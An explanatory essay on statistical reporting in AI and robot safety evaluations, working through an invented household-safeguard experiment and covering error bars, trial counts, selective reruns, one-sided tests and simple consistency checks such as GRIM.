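In the laundry scenario from the invented data, violations rose from 0 to 3 while the total for all ten scenarios fell from 50 to 20. Suppose a laundry violation means a heavy blanket landed on the baby's face, and a violation in any other scenario means the robot came too close to something but nobody got hurt. If each laundry violation counts as w ordinary ones, the total harm was 50 without the safeguard and 17 + 3w with it. The safeguard therefore made this set of trials worse if a blanket on the baby's face counts as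 more than 11 near misses. If it counts as 100, the harm rose from 50 to 317.

The test of the laundry scenario showed that the increase there could be chance, but the highly significant average doesn't rule out a real increase. More laundry trials could settle whether it is real, but the value of w would still be a judgment about harm, which people in the household may reasonably want to make for themselves.

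### What an imperfect test is good for

Ruling out chance can still help people decide, even though every test is imperfect. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, broadly agrees. It warns that safety scores can improve while the underlying property remains uncertain, but it considers benchmark scores useful evidence when read with care. Researchers also rule out chance less often than they should. The survey cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

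Test results can still help in choosing between systems. If one safeguard clearly beats another in testing, and nothing suggests that the test favours it, it is the better choice even if only half of its advantage carries over to real use. Tests are also good for rejecting safeguards, because one that doesn't reduce violations in scenarios its own developers chose is unlikely to do better in an unfamiliar kitchen.

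Whether bias could explain a significant reduction depends on how large the reduction is compared with the likely bias. In *HazardArena*, the rate fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, so a large reduction would remain even after subtracting a bias of 10 or 20 points. For the invented safeguard, the scenario-level interval for the average reduction starts at 0.4 points, so correcting for a bias of half a point in the safeguard's favour would make the interval include zero.

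Whether a significant reduction is enough to justify using the robot also depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. The invented results would justify a supervised trial in a few homes, with the laundry task switched off and someone ready to stop the robot, but not leaving the robot alone with a baby.

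## Common errors in reporting safety statistics

A careful experiment is of little use to readers if the report omits the number of trials or the uncertainty in the results. Three reviews suggest that such omissions are common in AI and robotics, although none looked specifically at safety results.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and searched their titles and abstracts for keywords. A language model screened the matches, and 29 experts read the remaining papers. The 16% figure quoted earlier comes from this review, which first describes it as the share of papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It later describes the figure as the share that "conducted any statistical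 testing". A paper with error bars but no test fits only the first description, so the share that ran a test may be lower than 16%.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, lists 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested policies on real robots. None reported confidence intervals, and most ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. Arkhangelskiy doesn't explain how he chose the 13, and he lists a fourteenth, which reports Bayesian intervals, separately as a counter-example. The list includes some of the best-known robot policies, but it can't show how common the omission is across the field.

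*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* covers 113 papers on robot hands, drawn from six bibliographies that began with well-known works and grew through searches. Of these papers, 70 state how many real-robot trials they ran. But 24 of the 113 had no real-robot experiment, so the fairer figure is 70 of 89, or 79%. The survey's first count found only 55 papers with a stated number of trials because it missed 15 that gave the number task by task instead of as a single figure. Reviews like this can therefore make reporting look worse than it is.

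### Sizes without rates or units

Readers need the violation counts with and without the safeguard, as well as the percentage reduction, to tell a strong result from a weak one. The safeguard cut violations by 60% in the invented data. A fall from 5 to 2 violations in 200 trials is also a 60% reduction, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.45 for it.

A relative change also depends on which outcome the report counts. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, a reminder to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate from 90.1% to 84.6%, a relative reduction of 6%. In the same trials, the share of responses without a violation rose from 9.9% to 15.4%, so a report could accurately claim 56% more safe responses. The paper avoids this problem by giving the violation rates with and without the reminder.

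Confusing percent with percentage points can also hide most of an improvement. If a report on the invented data said that violations "fell by 15%", readers would think the safeguard had prevented 7 or 8 violations instead of 30.

Regression tables can cause the same confusion. Nakao and Takemoto report a "standardized coefficient" of −0.105 for the effect of model size on the violation rate. That term often means that the outcome, as well as the predictor, is measured in standard deviations. The effect would then be only about 3 percentage points, based on the spread across all 72 models. But the table's intercept is 0.692, and it would be close to zero if the researchers had standardised the outcome. The coefficient is therefore in units of the violation rate and means a decrease of 10.5 percentage points. Stating the units in the table would have made this clear.

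Readers can't judge the size of a difference from a p-value alone. One study compared seven families of language models and found a p-value of about 0.00000009, which is very strong evidence that the families differ. The size of the differences is clearer from the average violation rates, which were 13.5% for Claude models and 80.7% for Llama models. A report should give the effect size and its confidence interval first, then the p-value.

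Some reports also print "p = 0.000", usually because software has rounded a small number to three decimal places. Both 0.00008, the pooled p-value for the invented data, and 0.0004 would appear this way, but only the first would pass a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests. "p < 0.001" is correct, and the actual value is better. Some tests can't produce a p-value small enough to round to 0.000. For example, ten scenario differences have only 1,024 patterns of signs, so a two-sided permutation test on them can't give a p-value below 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

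### Uncertainty that readers can't interpret

Readers can't interpret an error bar unless it is labeled as a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. Suppose a chart shows a baseline violation rate of 25%, with an error bar of 3 points either way. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 31% if the bar shows one standard error, but from 22% to 28% if the bar is already a 95% interval.

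Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that a bar of one standard error either way captures the true value only about 68% of the time, while people tend to read it as near certainty. The type of bar matters most when readers compare two systems by eye. If two bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006 when they show 95% confidence intervals and about 0.16 when they show standard errors, even though the charts look identical.

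Arawjo found that when AI companies publish error bars at all, the bars usually show standard errors and often have no clear label. Scale AI reports averages with a "±" figure that it doesn't explain. Anthropic describes the bars on one chart as "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without stating whether they are standard errors or intervals. If this description is literal, the bars measure only how much results vary when the model repeats the same problems, so they would be too short for a claim about new problems. These are examples Arawjo came across, not a systematic count. The only 95% intervals he found were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

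A good label gives the type of interval, its confidence level and the unit of analysis, such as "95% confidence intervals, treating scenarios as the sample". If the label is missing, readers can sometimes work out what the bar means from the number of trials. In the invented data, the baseline rate has a standard error of 3.1 points if all 200 trials are independent, so a bar of 3 points must be one standard error calculated on that assumption.

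Many reports give the number of trials but not the number of scenarios. "We ran 200 trials per condition" could mean 200 scenarios tested once each, ten tested 20 times each, or two tested 100 times each. If the safeguard's effect varied between scenarios as much as it does in the invented data, the standard error for a claim about new scenarios would be 3.8 points with 200 scenarios, 6.5 with ten and 12.6 with two.

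*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that trial counts were ambiguous throughout its field. Of the 70 papers that stated a number of real trials, 39 gave the number per task or condition, 24 gave only a grand total, and 7 did not make the basis clear. One paper reported 240 trials and another reported 20 for experiments of comparable size because they counted trials differently. Reports should state the number of scenarios, the number of trials per scenario in each condition, and how the evaluators chose the scenarios.

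Reports should give the sample size for each correlation, because the width of the confidence interval depends on it. A correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.89 with ten scenarios, and 0.43 to 0.73 with 72. Wrongly using all 400 trials as the sample size, instead of the ten scenarios, would give an interval of 0.53 to 0.66.

### Missing runs and selected results

Robot trials sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, such as a camera losing its connection, and evaluators reasonably want to repeat them. But they may look for such reasons mainly when the result disappoints them. Suppose a safeguard has no effect, and the robot breaks the rule in 25% of trials with or without it. If an evaluator reruns every violation in the safeguarded condition once and keeps only the second result, the recorded violation rate will be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, an apparent reduction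 of 75%. If the evaluator reruns only half of the violations, the recorded rate will be about 16%, which still looks like a solid improvement.

Relabelling doubtful runs can have a similar effect. The dexterous-hand survey describes a simulated study in which one robot hands an object to another. Other authors often cite the study's 94% success rate, but that figure includes runs in which the simulator failed to handle a collision and the object passed through the giver's hand. Without those runs, the success rate would measure something closer to what readers expect.

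Evaluators should set the rules for excluding and rerunning trials before the experiment, have someone apply them without knowing which system was running, and report how many trials were affected in each condition. If the exclusions could change the conclusion, the report should also give the result with those trials included. It should state how many trials the evaluators planned and why they stopped, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping at a good one produces extra false positives.

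GPT-4.1, the language model that wrote most of Nakao and Takemoto's harmful instructions, refused to write any for three of the nine categories, so the researchers used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, for those. One of the three, tampering with medical devices, had some of the highest violation rates. Because the researchers disclosed this, readers can see that differences between categories might partly reflect which model wrote the instructions. Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote some unsuitable instructions by hand, but they don't say how many.

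Reporting only the best training run can also exaggerate a result. Training usually involves random choices, controlled by a number called a seed, so training the same policy with five seeds produces five slightly different robots. Suppose all five have a true violation rate of 10% and an evaluator tests each one in 200 independent trials. The lowest of the five observed rates will be about 7.5% on average, just by chance. If the robots' true rates differ, the best one will look better still, but it won't represent what the training method usually produces. Evaluators should report the results for every seed. When there are only three seeds, the dexterous-hand survey recommends giving the range and stating that it isn't a confidence interval.

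The same goes for subgroups. Arkhangelskiy compared two robot policies, GR00T and OpenPI, on moving objects from one bin to another, and recorded where the camera stood:

| Position of the camera | GR00T, items completed | OpenPI, items completed |
|---|---|---|
| Same side as the destination bin | 57.8% | 51.1% |
| Opposite side | 35.6% | 45.0% |

If a report had covered only one camera position, either policy could have come out ahead, depending on the position chosen. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. In these tests, a third policy, ACT, ranked third on average completion time but first on how often it beat a human's time. Arkhangelskiy published all of these results. Evaluators should name their main measure and any subgroups in advance, report the others too, and label any comparison they thought of later as exploratory. To claim that the safeguard works better in one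 subgroup than in another, they need to test the difference directly, because a significant result in only one subgroup doesn't show that the subgroups differ.

### A test that changes between methods and results

Nakao and Takemoto compared the violation rates of proprietary and open-weight models with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the models together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They describe the test as two-sided in their methods section but as one-sided in their results section, where they report a p-value below 0.0001. Both descriptions remain in the second and current version of the paper.

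A two-sided test counts extreme results in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only those in the direction the researchers predicted. When the observed effect is in that direction, the one-sided p-value is usually half the two-sided one. Here the discrepancy makes no practical difference, because doubling a p-value below 0.0001 gives a value below 0.0002. The two groups' median rates are also very far apart.

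An evaluator who switches from a two-sided to a one-sided test after seeing the data could make a borderline result significant. For example, the permutation test on the ten invented scenarios gives a two-sided p-value of 0.059 and a one-sided p-value of 0.029. Readers can detect the switch only if the report states which test the evaluators planned, and the best proof of that plan is an analysis plan published before the experiment.

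A one-sided test for improvement can't detect harm, which is a further weakness in safety work. The hospital-robot study used one to test whether medical training made language models safer. The p-value of 0.451 shows no significant improvement, but the test could not have shown that the training made the models more dangerous, however strong the evidence. Doubling the p-value gives a two-sided value of about 0.90, so there was no sign here of an average change in either direction.

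The values stated in a paper can also differ from those in its code. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* compared papers with their published code and found such a difference in 8 of 63. One paper reported 32,000 simulated training environments, while its code specified 8,000. These discrepancies concern training, not statistical tests, and the published code may not be the version that produced the results. Evaluators can prevent both problems by publishing the exact analysis script and the result of every trial.

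### Checks a reader can do

Simple arithmetic can reveal some reporting errors. For example, a violation rate of 33% is impossible with 20 trials, because 6 violations make 30% and 7 make 35%. Two trials may be missing, since 6 violations in 18 trials make 33%. The figure could also be a typing error or an average over several conditions.

Psychologists use a more general form of this check, called GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), on averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. The average multiplied by the number of answers has to equal a whole number, allowing for rounding.

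The hospital-robot study tested each model with 270 instructions, so every violation rate and over-refusal rate should be a whole number divided by 270. Of twelve such rates the paper gives for individual models, eleven fit. The exception is the 33.5% over-refusal rate for Claude Opus 4.6, since 90 refusals would be 33.3% and 91 would be 33.7%. One response may have been missing, since 90 out of 269 is 33.5%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion. The eleven matches are reassuring because only about 27% of percentages with one decimal place are possible with 270 responses.

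GRIM can't detect errors in percentages when there are too many trials. With 100 or more trials, every whole percentage is possible, and with 1,000 or more, every percentage with one decimal place is possible. GRIM also doesn't apply to scores that can take any value, such as the force of a collision. A failed check shows that the reported numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong or why.

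Readers can also check a p-value by recomputing it from the test statistic and degrees of freedom. In the invented data, the t-test on the ten scenario differences gave t = 2.32 with 9 degrees of freedom, which any statistics program will convert to a two-sided p-value of about 0.045. A report that gave p = 0.005 for the same test would contain a mistake, because that p-value requires a t of about 3.69.

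A program called statcheck finds test results written in the standard format of psychology papers, recalculates each p-value and flags those that don't match. It can't check a result that lacks the test statistic or the degrees of freedom. It can also wrongly flag a one-sided or corrected p-value if the text doesn't mention the adjustment. For example, the one-sided p-value for t = 2.32 is about 0.023.

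The statistics in the hospital-robot study pass this kind of check. The comparison of model families gave a chi-squared statistic of 43.48 with 6 degrees of freedom, which matches the published p-value. The p-values for the correlations between violation rate and release date also match their coefficients and sample sizes.

Several other checks take less than a minute:

- The estimated difference should lie halfway between the ends of an ordinary confidence interval. For the invented data, halfway between 7.7 and 22.3 is 15.
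- For an odds ratio or a rate ratio, multiply the two ends and take the square root. The pooled odds ratio had an interval of 0.19 to 0.59, and √(0.19 × 0.59) is 0.33, as it should be.
- A 95% interval and a p-value from the same test must agree. If the interval for a difference excludes zero, the p-value must be below 0.05.
- Totals should add up and stay the same throughout. The dexterous-hand survey's trial counts pass, since 39 + 24 + 7 is 70, but the survey gives the size of its whole collection as 219 works in one place and 223 in another.

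Passing all of these checks shows only that the numbers are consistent. The pooled analysis of the invented data passes them but is still the wrong analysis for a claim about new scenarios.

### A model report

Bean and colleagues provide a checklist for authors that includes stating the sample size, justifying its statistical power and giving uncertainty estimates for all main scores. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped. The dexterous-hand survey's proposed protocol adds the raw counts, the exact definition of success and the name of the interval method.

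One sentence could summarize the invented experiment: "In ten hand-picked household scenarios, the safeguard reduced violations from 25% to 10% of trials, but violations rose in two scenarios, including one with a sleeping baby." The full report needs a longer paragraph. In the version below, both the data and the details of how the evaluators ran the trials are invented.

> The evaluators chose ten household scenarios by hand and ran each one 20 times without the safeguard and 20 times with it, in random order. They fixed these numbers in advance, ran every planned trial, and excluded or repeated none. A reviewer labelled each trial without knowing which version was running, and the analysis does not correct for labelling errors. The robot broke a safety rule in 50 of 200 trials (25%) without the safeguard and in 20 of 200 (10%) with it, a reduction of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence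 interval is 8 to 22 points for these ten scenarios, and 0.4 to 29.6 points for the average over similar scenarios (planned two-sided t-test on the ten differences, t = 2.32, 9 degrees of freedom, p = 0.045). A permutation test on the same differences gave p = 0.059, so the evidence for an average reduction in new scenarios is borderline. The violation rate fell in seven scenarios, stayed the same in one and rose in two. The largest fall was in carrying a knife past a child, from 12 violations in 20 trials to 2. The largest rise was in folding laundry beside a sleeping baby, from 0 to 3, with a 95% interval from a 4-point fall to a 36-point rise. The evaluators advise against using the robot for that task until they have run more trials. In any one new scenario, the safeguard's effect could plausibly range from a 56-point fall to a 26-point rise. The appendix gives the counts for all ten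 scenarios, the result of every trial and the analysis script.
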